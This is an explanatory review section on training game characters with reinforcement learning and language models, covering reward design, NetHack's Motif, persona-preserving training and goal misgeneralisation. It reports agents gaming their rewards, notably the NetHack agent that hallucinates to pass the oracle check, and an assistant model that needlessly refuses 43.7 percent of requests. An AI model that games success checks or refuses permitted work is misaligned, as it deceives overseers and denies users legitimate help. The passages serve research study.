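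GPT-4 also improved on human reward functions, even poor ones, when it started from them. The researchers suggest that people usually know which facts matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. If so, the method would suit a designer who knows that mud and clean clothes matter but not how much weight to give each in the reward.

Game researchers have since adapted the idea. *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn a story into a reward, though for a program that generates game levels rather than for a character.

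### Adjusting the weights in a racing game

In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) gave the language model a smaller task. The team, mostly from Electronic Arts, programmed four reward terms for a racing car, based on its speed, whether it left the road, its position across the road and how well it followed the track. The model, OpenAI's o3, could change only the weight of each term. The team asked for a car that would complete laps as fast as possible without leaving the track.

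After each round of training, the language model received the earlier weights and a few statistics, such as the share of laps completed and the average speed. A human expert did the same job from the same text, and neither saw the car drive. The table gives the share of test drives in which the car finished its lap.

| Round | Weights from the language model | Weights from the expert |
|---|---|---|
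| First attempt | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The expert's last change doubled the penalty for leaving the road from 50 to 100. The car then ran out of time in 52 percent of its drives, much as heavy collision penalties had made Gran Turismo agents drive timidly. The drop may also be partly due to chance, because results with the final weights varied enormously between random seeds. In practice, a developer would keep the agent from round four. One expert and one task are too few to show whether the expert or the language model tunes better, but the experiment does show that a language model can find workable weights without help from an RL specialist.

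The instructions told the model to give zero weight to any term the request did not mention. This prevents unrequested changes, but it also prevents the model from filling in what the designer left unsaid, where its common sense would be most useful. Afonso and colleagues also leave the choice of statistics to the user. If nobody records how smoothly the car steers, the model cannot detect bad steering.

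They hope studios will use the method to retune characters automatically when a game's levels or physics change, but the experiment did not test this.

### Judging messages in NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as a judge instead. Its agent plays *NetHack*, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and a new map every time. On 10 to 20 percent of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens."

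The researchers first collected screens from games played by an ordinary agent at different stages of its training. They then showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which message was a better sign, allowing it to choose neither. Next, a much smaller network learned to give each message a number, r, that would reproduce these choices. It treats the probability of preferring message a to message b as

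P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If opening a door has a value of 2 and bumping into a wall has a value of 0, the network predicts that the judge will choose the door about 88 percent of the time.

The agent then trains on an intrinsic reward based on these numbers. Messages below a threshold earn nothing, and any other message m earns

r(m) / N(m)^β

where N(m) counts how often that message has appeared in the current game. If β is 1, the fourth door earns a quarter as much as the first. This makes it less attractive to repeat one rewarded act, the problem that kept the man in *9:05* in the shower.

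Llama 2 is needed only before the agent starts training, so a game would not need to run it during play. However, the small network's only input is the game's messages, so it cannot reward or discourage behaviour that the game does not print a message about.

An agent trained on Motif's intrinsic reward alone got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The score-trained agent hurried down to levels it was too weak to survive. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained with Motif were also less likely to kill their own pets. In two harder tasks, the game gave a reward only for reaching the third or the fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with that reward alone never succeeded, and adding a standard curiosity bonus did not help. Agents with Motif's reward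 made good progress.

The researchers produced different playing styles by adding a line to the judge's instructions. In one version the judge was to prefer agents that "maximize their gold", in another those that went down the dungeon, and in a third those that fought. Compared with an agent whose judge had no added line, the gold collector gathered 106 percent more gold, the descender went down 17 percent more often and the monster slayer made 150 percent more kills.

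A designer could therefore get three characters from three sentences, though each character would need a new set of judgements and a new training run. The comparison covers only each character's main goal, so it doesn't show whether the first two characters also avoided fighting, as they were supposed to. The messages favoured for the monster slayer included missing a newt as well as hitting one, so it was rewarded for fighting even when it missed.

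### Dreaming of the oracle

In one task, the agent earned a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without examples of human play, but an agent trained on both the task reward and Motif's reward succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If the agent survived long enough, the monster came to look like the oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted this.

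The researchers call this "misalignment by composition". An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick, and one trained on Motif's reward alone played sensibly and cautiously, but an agent trained on both cheated. The task reward already contained the loophole, which had seemed harmless because no agent could survive long enough to reach it until Motif's reward taught agents to survive. A designer who adds a well-meant style reward to an old game score might expose loopholes in the score in the same way.

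The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the outcome. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. A designer could not have told from the two prompts which one would lead to cheating. On a corrected version of the task, which did not count hallucinations, the agent still found the oracle, but less often.

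Rewards that are harmless on their own can also combine badly in simpler ways. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, a squad of five NPCs earned a small reward for staying near its opponent. To teach the squad to retreat on command, the researchers added a bonus for distance, which was at first large enough to cancel the reward for closeness. When the opponent also kept its distance, both sides backed away and the squad collected reward without fighting. The researchers halved the bonus and stopped training the squad to retreat against that kind of opponent.

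### Playing the character from a description

A language model can also play the character itself, choosing actions based on a persona the designer writes in plain language. Its training text includes many accounts of people getting ready for work, so it can have a man covered in mud wash without needing a reward for it. It can play a thief, a servant or a character nobody has thought of before. Changing the description can change the behaviour at once, without a ten-day training run. For a character who mostly talks, or for a slow text game, a studio seems to have little reason to begin with reward design.

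One reason to train characters is to avoid running a large model for every decision. A character in a fast game may need several decisions a second, and there may be dozens of characters at once. The combat study avoided this by using an RL policy to control the NPCs' movements, while Mistral 7B, a small language model running on the researchers' own laptop, chose one of four tactics for the squad every five seconds. Against an opponent that switched between tactics, the squad's share of wins rose from 11 to 24 percent. The squad also did better against an evasive opponent, but worse against an aggressive one.

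However, the language model favoured the same order whichever opponent the squad faced, choosing to surround the opponent in 83.8 percent of 2,430 decisions. A fixed order to surround might have done about as well, but the researchers did not test one. Only the squad with the language model had trained with extra rewards for the four tactics, so the difference in wins may not come from the model's choices. A stronger model than Mistral 7B, which is small by current standards, might choose better but would take more computing power.

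A persona may also influence the model's choices less as a long game goes on. The model bases each choice on the persona description, which is only a few sentences at the start, and on the record of what has happened, which keeps growing. Thespian's thief does not have this problem in the same form, because training has built his habits into the network.

The last argument is that nothing penalises a prompted model for ignoring its persona. An RL agent that ignores its character loses reward, and training corrects it. A prompted model relies only on its general tendency to follow instructions, which competes with its other tendencies. In both the robot dog study and *The Story Shapes the Agent*, the situation sometimes affected behaviour more than the persona did.

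Some of these arguments support approaches other than rewarding individual acts. A studio could have a large prompted model play the character in advance and train a small model to copy it, as the robot dog's designers did, or use RL to make the language model itself better at staying in character.

### How training for right answers affects a persona

Much recent training of language models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Like the score in *9:05*, this reward does not depend on how the model reaches its answer.

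*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh et al., 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models worse at playing a persona. Two models were told to solve maths problems as a kindergartener, and a third model judged which one sounded more like a small child. The judge chose Llama 3.1 8B, which had no RLVR training, in 50.2 percent of comparisons. It chose the much larger Qwen3-32B, which had RLVR training, in 33 percent, and the rest were ties. Since the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, the result only hints that RLVR makes models worse at playing a persona.

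The researchers explain the effect as a filter on styles. In their simplified model, the share of answers in a given style after training is proportional to

(share before training) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) μ]

where μ is the chance of a correct answer in that style, and β controls how closely the model has to stick to its original behaviour. Suppose that β makes the bracket equal to 1 + 10μ. A childlike style that is right 20 percent of the time gets a factor of 3, and a textbook style that is right 80 percent of the time gets a factor of 9. If the model used the two equally often before, it will now use the childlike style only a quarter of the time. Nobody penalised childish language. It became rarer because it led to fewer correct answers.

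The remedy, PerMix-RLVR, leaves the reward unchanged and puts a randomly chosen persona in front of every training problem. In the same example, a kindergartener persona might raise the childlike style to 90 percent before training. The filter would then reduce it to 75 percent, so the persona mostly survives and the model practises solving problems in that voice.

To test this, the team trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B in different ways on the same school maths problems. They measured persona consistency with PersonaGym, a role-playing test where higher scores are better, using personas that had not appeared in training. Accuracy is the average across personas on a harder set of maths problems.

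| Training | Persona consistency | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 42.5% |
| Copying worked solutions | 2.53 | 34.6% |
| Copying solutions rewritten in a persona's voice | 3.31 | 37.4% |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 46.8% |
| PerMix-RLVR | 3.41 | 47.1% |

RLVR lowered persona consistency by only 0.13, while copying ordinary solutions lowered it five times as much. Narrow training of any kind may therefore weaken a persona, and the evidence against verifiable rewards in particular is limited. The remedy looks more useful, because it improved consistency without lowering accuracy, and it raised accuracy under the least helpful persona from 34 to 41 percent. But the filter does not fully explain why the remedy worked. In the worked example the childlike style still declines, whereas the real model became more consistent than before any training.

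Oh and colleagues did not train or test on games. If the same thing happens in games, a language model trained only to win would gradually play its thief, adventurer and coward in much the same way, because the tactics that win most often would replace the others. Mixing personas into the training games would be easy to try, but it adds no reward for staying in character, so a model playing a coward would still learn to fight if fighting won more often.

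### Choosing a behaviour and carrying it out

*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) rewards the persona directly. It separates choosing a behaviour, which it calls selection, from carrying it out, which it calls realisation. A model playing a guard fails at selection if it challenges its own captain at the gate, and at realisation if it rightly challenges a stranger but forgets to ask for his papers.

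The study covers one persona, a professional who takes responsibility for results. The professional asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, points out false assumptions and holds a position until better evidence appears. The opposite of each behaviour is sometimes correct. For instance, the professional should answer a clear request without asking for more information.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from written examples who the character is, which principles it follows and when they apply, and how it handles complete tasks. In the second, the researchers remove the description and use RL. Every training task has a label for the right behaviour, such as "ask" or "answer", and the reward is

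R = λ₁ × [right behaviour] + λ₂ × [right behaviour] × quality

The bracket is 1 if the model chose the labelled behaviour and 0 otherwise. With both weights at 0.5, a model that correctly asks a question of quality 0.6 receives a reward of 0.8. A model that answers when it should have asked receives 0, however good the answer is.

The team compared the trained model, R²A, with Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and with Qwen3-8B given a fixed description of the persona. Across 12 tests matched to the four principles, the description improved Qwen3-8B's results in six and worsened them in six, while R²A beat the original model in ten. A test of when to ask for clarification shows how the description could worsen results.

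| Version | Asks when something is missing | Answers when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| With persona description | 82.2% | 54.5% |
| RL stage only | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| R²A | 85.1% | 77.3% |

The description made the model ask more questions even when it had no need to. A prompt that tells a character to be a thief could likewise make him steal from friends as well as strangers. The researchers tried 165 versions of the description, and none matched R²A's combination of acting on the persona when it should and leaving it aside when it should not.

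The RL stage needed the examples too. Without them, the model learned to earn plenty of reward by always answering, and it stopped asking questions altogether. R²A also refused too often. In a test of needless refusals, it turned down 43.7 percent of requests, compared with 21.5 percent for the original model and 69.5 percent for the version with the description.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model when a trait applies, at least for this persona. But a responsible professional is close to what most people want from an assistant, and existing tests already define when it should ask or answer. A studio would have to label the equivalent situations for its thief, deciding which purses he takes or leaves and whom he would never rob. Zhang and colleagues also built the persona into the model's weights, so a second character would need another set of examples and labels, and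 probably another training run.

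## Does the learned behaviour carry over to new situations?

A studio cannot run new training every time it adds a shopkeeper or moves a wall. A character who has learned to wash before work needs to do so in a house he has never seen, and a thief needs to recognise something worth stealing in a new town. Few of the studies described so far tested either ability.

### What counts as a new situation

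The smallest change between training and testing is a new random seed, the number that fixes a game's chance events. Peng and colleagues changed only the seed, so the man in *9:05* could score well by repeating a memorised route. On a new map that route would not work, and he would have to recognise a bathroom when he came to one. With a new character, the policy has to act on a persona it did not train on. A new game may change the commands and objects as well.

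Some of ChatGPT's stories do not fit the game, but using them does not test whether behaviour carries over to new situations, because the agent still trains in the game it will later play. Similarly, a norm classifier trained on a children's comic can judge sentences from elsewhere, but the agents that used such classifiers trained separately in each game.

*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (Hong, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, provides the most direct test of new characters. Its system, PCSP, uses one policy for every character and gives that policy a description of the persona to play. The table groups the main studies by what was new during testing.

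| What was new | Study | Did the character train on it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Peng and colleagues, human-written stories | No |
| Random seed | Cui and colleagues, thief and adventurer | No |
| Human opponents on familiar tracks | Wurman and colleagues | No |
| Map | Klissarov and colleagues, *NetHack* | No |
| Larger game with most of the same rules | Roy and colleagues | Yes |
| Wording of the actions | Al Nahian and colleagues | Yes |
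| Story that does not fit the game | Peng and colleagues, ChatGPT's stories | Yes |
| Character blended from two old ones | Cui and colleagues, rogue | Yes, briefly |
| Character, outside games | Oh and colleagues, PerMix-RLVR | No |
| Character with a new occupation | Hong, small life simulation | No |
| Map in a commercial game engine | Hong, Unreal Engine | No |
| Game | Hendrycks and colleagues; Ammanabrolu and colleagues, GALAD | Yes, though the norm model did not |
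| Game, and two new characters | Hong, Melting Pot | The game yes, the characters no |

A "yes" in the last column is evidence that the training method works in more than one setting, not that a trained character does. None of these studies moved a trained character into a game with different commands.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent in a new place may become clumsy and fall into pits, or it may move as skilfully as before but towards the wrong thing. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

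Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct and the agent earned it in the intended way, so this is not reward hacking. But "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so the reward favoured neither. The agent learned to go right, which was probably easier.

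The same confusion can arise with manners. In *9:05* the bathroom is south of the bedroom, so the story-trained agent's near-perfect record is equally consistent with knowing that it should wash and with having learned only to go south and type a certain command. An agent that had learned only the direction and the command might go to the wrong room in another house.

Langosco and colleagues found several versions of the problem. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. A servant trained to obey a king in a red robe might likewise obey anyone in red. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected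 every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worth nothing. A character could similarly come to value a step in a routine, and keep fetching coats after everyone in the house has one.

More varied training helps only if the variety separates the intended goal from other goals that would earn the same reward. When just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. The levels already differed in layout and difficulty, which taught the agent to handle new obstacles but didn't teach it that the coin was the goal.

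### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few exceptions in training can fail to correct the agent. Suppose a mouse in a maze can score between 0 and 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner can lose at most 1 point in each of those levels, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If α is 0.01 and training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best score, it may produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

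In two of three maze games, agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels pursued the wrong goal until the two goals required different behaviour in about 10 percent of the levels. In the third game, 1 percent was enough. A designer therefore cannot rely on the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun.

The proposed remedy is to look for situations in which the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is called regret:

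regret = best possible score in a level − the agent's score there

A mouse that ignores cheese has low regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A second program keeps the levels with the highest regret and gives the agent more practice on them. Every version of this method taught the mouse to find the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels had it away from the corner. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative.

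That version used an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available outside a small maze. More practical versions estimated the best score from the agent's own past attempts, but one of them did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agents rarely scored well by chance in the informative levels, so the program underestimated how much better they could have done there.

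The method also assumes that the character designer's reward is right in the unusual cases it finds. If the man earns reward for eating whatever is in the larder, he will earn it in a stranger's house too, and training him in more strangers' houses won't change that.

A readable policy could expose such faults earlier. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy written as a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that a person can follow. In its example, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, but had not learned to find a way around it. A designer could see this before building any test levels, though a tree for a character in a busy town would be much harder to read.

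*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict the problem from the training procedure. It covers more than 100 ways of training an agent, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It focuses on agents that pursue several goals in successive stages of training, and notes that researchers know comparatively little about how those stages affect an agent's behaviour in new settings. This matters for game characters because designers often train them in stages. Aytemiz and colleagues, for instance, taught their character the task first and the style afterwards.

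### One policy for 300 personas

Hong trained PCSP in a life-simulation game similar to *The Sims*. In the main version, four characters live on a grid of 36 cells and have eight needs, such as food, sleep, company and learning. They choose from 20 actions, four for moving and 16 for activities. Some activities differ only in how the character does them, such as eating quickly or slowly.

Combining 15 personality types with 20 occupations gave 300 personas, each described in two or three sentences. The policy trained on 240 of them. The other 60, used for testing, combined the same 15 personality types with four occupations that never appeared in training (HR manager, professor, data scientist and chef).

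A language model converts each character's description once into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The raw embeddings reflected occupation more than personality, so a small trained layer condenses them into 64 numbers better suited to predicting behaviour. The policy takes these 64 numbers and the game state as input whenever it chooses an action.

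A second network reads the record of what a character did during an episode, called its trajectory, and turns that into 64 numbers too. Training then tries to reduce an added quantity, the consistency loss:

loss = −ln( e^(s_own / 0.07) / Σₚ e^(sₚ / 0.07) )

Here sₚ is the similarity between the trajectory and persona p, s_own is its similarity to the character's own persona, and the sum covers all the personas being compared. With two personas, if the trajectory has a similarity of 0.5 to the character's own persona and 0.4 to the other, the fraction is about 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If the two similarities are equal, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. The loss is low when the second network can match a trajectory to the right persona.

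A separate diversity term encourages the policy to choose different actions for different personas in the same situation. Hong removed each part in turn and measured both the reward and the share of unseen personas that a program could identify from behaviour. With 60 candidates, random guessing would be right 1.7 percent of the time.

| Version | Reward | Unseen personas identified |
|---|---|---|
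| Full PCSP | 104.1 | 17.0% |
| Without the consistency loss | 118.4 | 1.7% |
| Without the diversity term | 122.1 | 16.0% |
| Persona joined directly to the game state | 107.0 | 28.3% |
| No persona | 100.3 | not reported |

When the job was new, joining the persona's numbers directly to the game state gave the best identification, at 17 times the rate of guessing. The full system normally uses those numbers to adjust each layer of the policy network instead, which worked better when the personality type was new.

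All these figures come from the small grid. In a version with 16 characters and 500 personas, full PCSP identified 4.0 percent of 100 unseen personas, compared with 1 percent for guessing. The larger set makes the task harder, but the advantage over guessing also shrank from tenfold to fourfold. A studio with thousands of characters would need to know whether that advantage shrinks further.

### Why the reward curve hides the failure

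Without the consistency loss, reward rose by 14 points, but the program's accuracy at telling characters apart fell to chance. Anyone choosing a version by reward alone would therefore have chosen this one.

The reward curve shows the average total reward across all characters, which combines points for meeting needs with points for behaving in character. The policy can therefore raise the total by gaining more of one than it loses of the other. For example, a recluse and a party-goer might each earn 80 points for meeting needs and 20 for behaving in character. If both switched to the same efficient routine, they might each earn 108 for meeting needs and 10 for behaving in character. The curve would rise from 100 to 118, even though the two characters would now behave identically.

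In Hong's results, total reward reveals little about whether a character's behaviour reflects its persona. A policy that received no persona still earned 100.3, only 3.8 less than full PCSP. The version without the consistency loss earned 118.4 and had an identification rate of 1.7 percent, while the version without the diversity term earned a similar 122.1 but had a rate of 16.0 percent. This comparison also suggests that a character can be identifiable without earning less.

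### Did the characters really become alike?

Hong concludes that the consistency loss makes behaviour traceable to a persona. But the network that matches trajectories to personas learns from the same loss, and Hong notes that without that loss, trajectories and personas "receive no alignment signal". If the identification test relies on that network, as the later Melting Pot tests explicitly do, it would fail even for characters who behaved very differently from one another. The fall to 1.7 percent may therefore reflect the network's lack of training more than the characters' behaviour.

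Other measurements give some support to this explanation. Hong ran both versions with 64 characters in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, and compared how often each character chose each action. The average correlation between characters was 0.379 with the consistency loss and 0.312 without it, so the characters trained without it were slightly more distinct. Their behaviour also followed their personas more closely. The correlation between how far apart two personas were and how much the policy differed between them was 0.236 to 0.257 with the loss and 0.569 without it.

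These results count against the claim that characters trained without the loss simply lost their personalities. But they too are inconclusive, because crowding in the engine changed what the characters could do, and in an early version of the small game the same correlation was higher with the loss. Training a new classifier separately on the recorded behaviour of each version would have given a fairer comparison.

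### What the persona bonuses explain

The reward in Hong's game already pays characters for acting in character. An activity that the persona prefers earns an extra 0.5. The main version also gives each action a hand-written personality profile and adds

0.3 × (similarity between the character's personality and the action's profile)

A sociable character therefore has a reason to seek company whether or not the training includes a consistency loss.

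Both versions kept these bonuses, so the bonuses alone cannot explain the gap between 17.0 and 1.7 percent. They probably do explain much of the fit between behaviour and persona, because they make solitude the right behaviour for a recluse. The consistency loss requires only that the second network can trace a trajectory to its persona. A recluse who always took three steps to the left before doing anything would satisfy it, as long as nobody else did the same.

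The clearest check would be to keep the loss and remove the bonuses. Hong says the earlier, 12-action version had no persona-dependent reward, and identification in that version was 19.3 percent with the loss and 1.7 percent without it. But the same passage of the paper lists the 0.5 bonus as part of the game's general reward, so that version may still have included it.

The result for new characters is nontrivial even with the bonuses, because the policy receives no reward during the test and has to infer from the embedding how a professor of a given temperament should behave. The bonuses also take less work to write than a list of rewards for each character, since 20 action profiles serve all 300 personas. But they still depend on a designer's judgement about which actions suit which people, and the policy cannot be expected to express a trait that those judgements leave out.

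### Readers and hand-written characters

Hong also tested whether people could recognise the personas. Thirty participants each read 30 lists of actions from the main version and chose which of two descriptions belonged to the character. They were right in 612 of 900 choices, or 68.0 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The share of correct answers varied widely between lists. At least 80 percent of participants chose correctly for half of the lists, but fewer than 40 percent did for five lists, where the behaviour suggested the wrong character. The survey recorded only totals for each list, and Hong's confidence interval of 64.9 to 71.0 percent treats all 900 answers as independent. Because they came from only 30 lists, the true uncertainty is larger. Participants also saw only characters trained with the consistency loss, so the survey cannot show whether the loss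 made them easier to recognise.

A further test used 50 personas written in the style of a game designer's notes. Some came from traits in *The Sims 3*, others from characters in *Animal Crossing*, *Stardew Valley* and the *Persona* series, and 12 were original. These texts were in English, while all the training texts were in Korean. For each persona, Hong compared the character's three most frequent actions with a list of actions that would suit it:

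- 22 were successes, with at least two matches
- 21 were partial successes, with one match
- 7 were failures, with none

Hong puts the chance of random actions producing two or more matches at about 9 percent, so 22 successes in 50, or 44 percent, is a good result. The combined figure of 86 percent for successes and partial successes is less impressive, because three random actions would include at least one suitable action about half the time. This assumes that four out of 20 actions are suitable, which fits the 9 percent figure.

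Five of the seven failures happened because the 20 actions could not express the persona. For example, a family-oriented caretaker had no way to protect anyone, and a gentle worker at an animal clinic had no way to show care. Training on more descriptions would not add the missing actions. In the other two cases, a cranky villager and a restless driver, the hand-written style bonus worked against the persona.

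### New games and new kinds of persona

Melting Pot is a set of games for testing how several learning agents behave together. Hong trained PCSP from scratch in three of them, which involve a shared stock of apples, a shared cleaning job and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Hong used ten personas for training and two for testing. None of the games had persona bonuses.

For the ten familiar personas, the second network identified the right persona from a trajectory 56 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Without the consistency loss, the rate was close to guessing, although the policies' choices differed more between personas than before. The loss can therefore make behaviour traceable to a persona without persona bonuses, but the test cannot show whether the behaviour suits that persona.

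The system failed on both new personas, a fast mover and a spinner. In 11 training runs, the network never ranked either one first for its own trajectory. Hong says this is because their embeddings lie among those of the trained personas and the system has not learned to tell them apart. In the life simulation, a new chef combined an unfamiliar job with a temperament that had appeared many times in training, whereas the spinner was a new kind of character. A designer can therefore expect PCSP to work better when a new persona recombines familiar traits than when it introduces a new one.

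### From the grid to a game engine

The Unreal Engine test came closest to a real change of setting. Hong used the policy trained on the small grid, without further training, to control 64 characters on a map with kitchens, offices, a gym and a park. The policy chose only what to do next, such as "eat quickly". A behaviour tree and the engine's navigation system then found a place for the action and carried it out.

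Characters given the 60 unseen personas failed at 0.04 percent of their chosen actions. They were about as distinct from one another as the trained characters, with an average correlation between action patterns of 0.368, compared with 0.383 for the trained ones. When Hong blanked out the trained characters' persona numbers, the correlation rose to 0.990, meaning that almost all of them behaved alike. The failure rate also rose, to 13.3 percent, because the characters crowded into the same places.

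A failure here means a character could not carry out an action, not that it acted out of character. In one session, the policy gave leisure 34 percent of its preference and study 29 percent, but leisure made up 0 percent of the activities characters completed and study 4 percent. Rest received 3 percent of the preference but made up 48 percent of completed activities. When the place a character wanted was unavailable, the behaviour tree sent it somewhere else, so players would have seen a studious character resting. The persona carried over to the new map better in the policy's choices than in what appeared on screen.

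Hong also let eight characters run for 30 minutes, longer than a training episode. For one persona, rest was the most common activity in every minute. Another was mostly sociable but moved between five kinds of activity. The characters kept their habits without memory because the policy received the same persona numbers at every step. However, Hong had chosen the four personas in this test because they were especially distinct, and a character who rests for half an hour is consistent but not necessarily believable.

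The main practical reason to use this design instead of prompting a language model at every step is speed. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, took 43.7 milliseconds to choose an action, while PCSP took 1.97. A game running at 60 frames per second has about 16.7 milliseconds for each frame, but characters in the Unreal test made a new choice at most every half second, which would leave time for one character controlled by the language model. With 64 characters, the model would have to make up to 128 choices a second, which would take about 5.6 seconds of computing for every second of play if it handled them one at a time. Batching would reduce that. Hong reports no identification score for the language model, so the comparison does not show which controller would play an unfamiliar character better.
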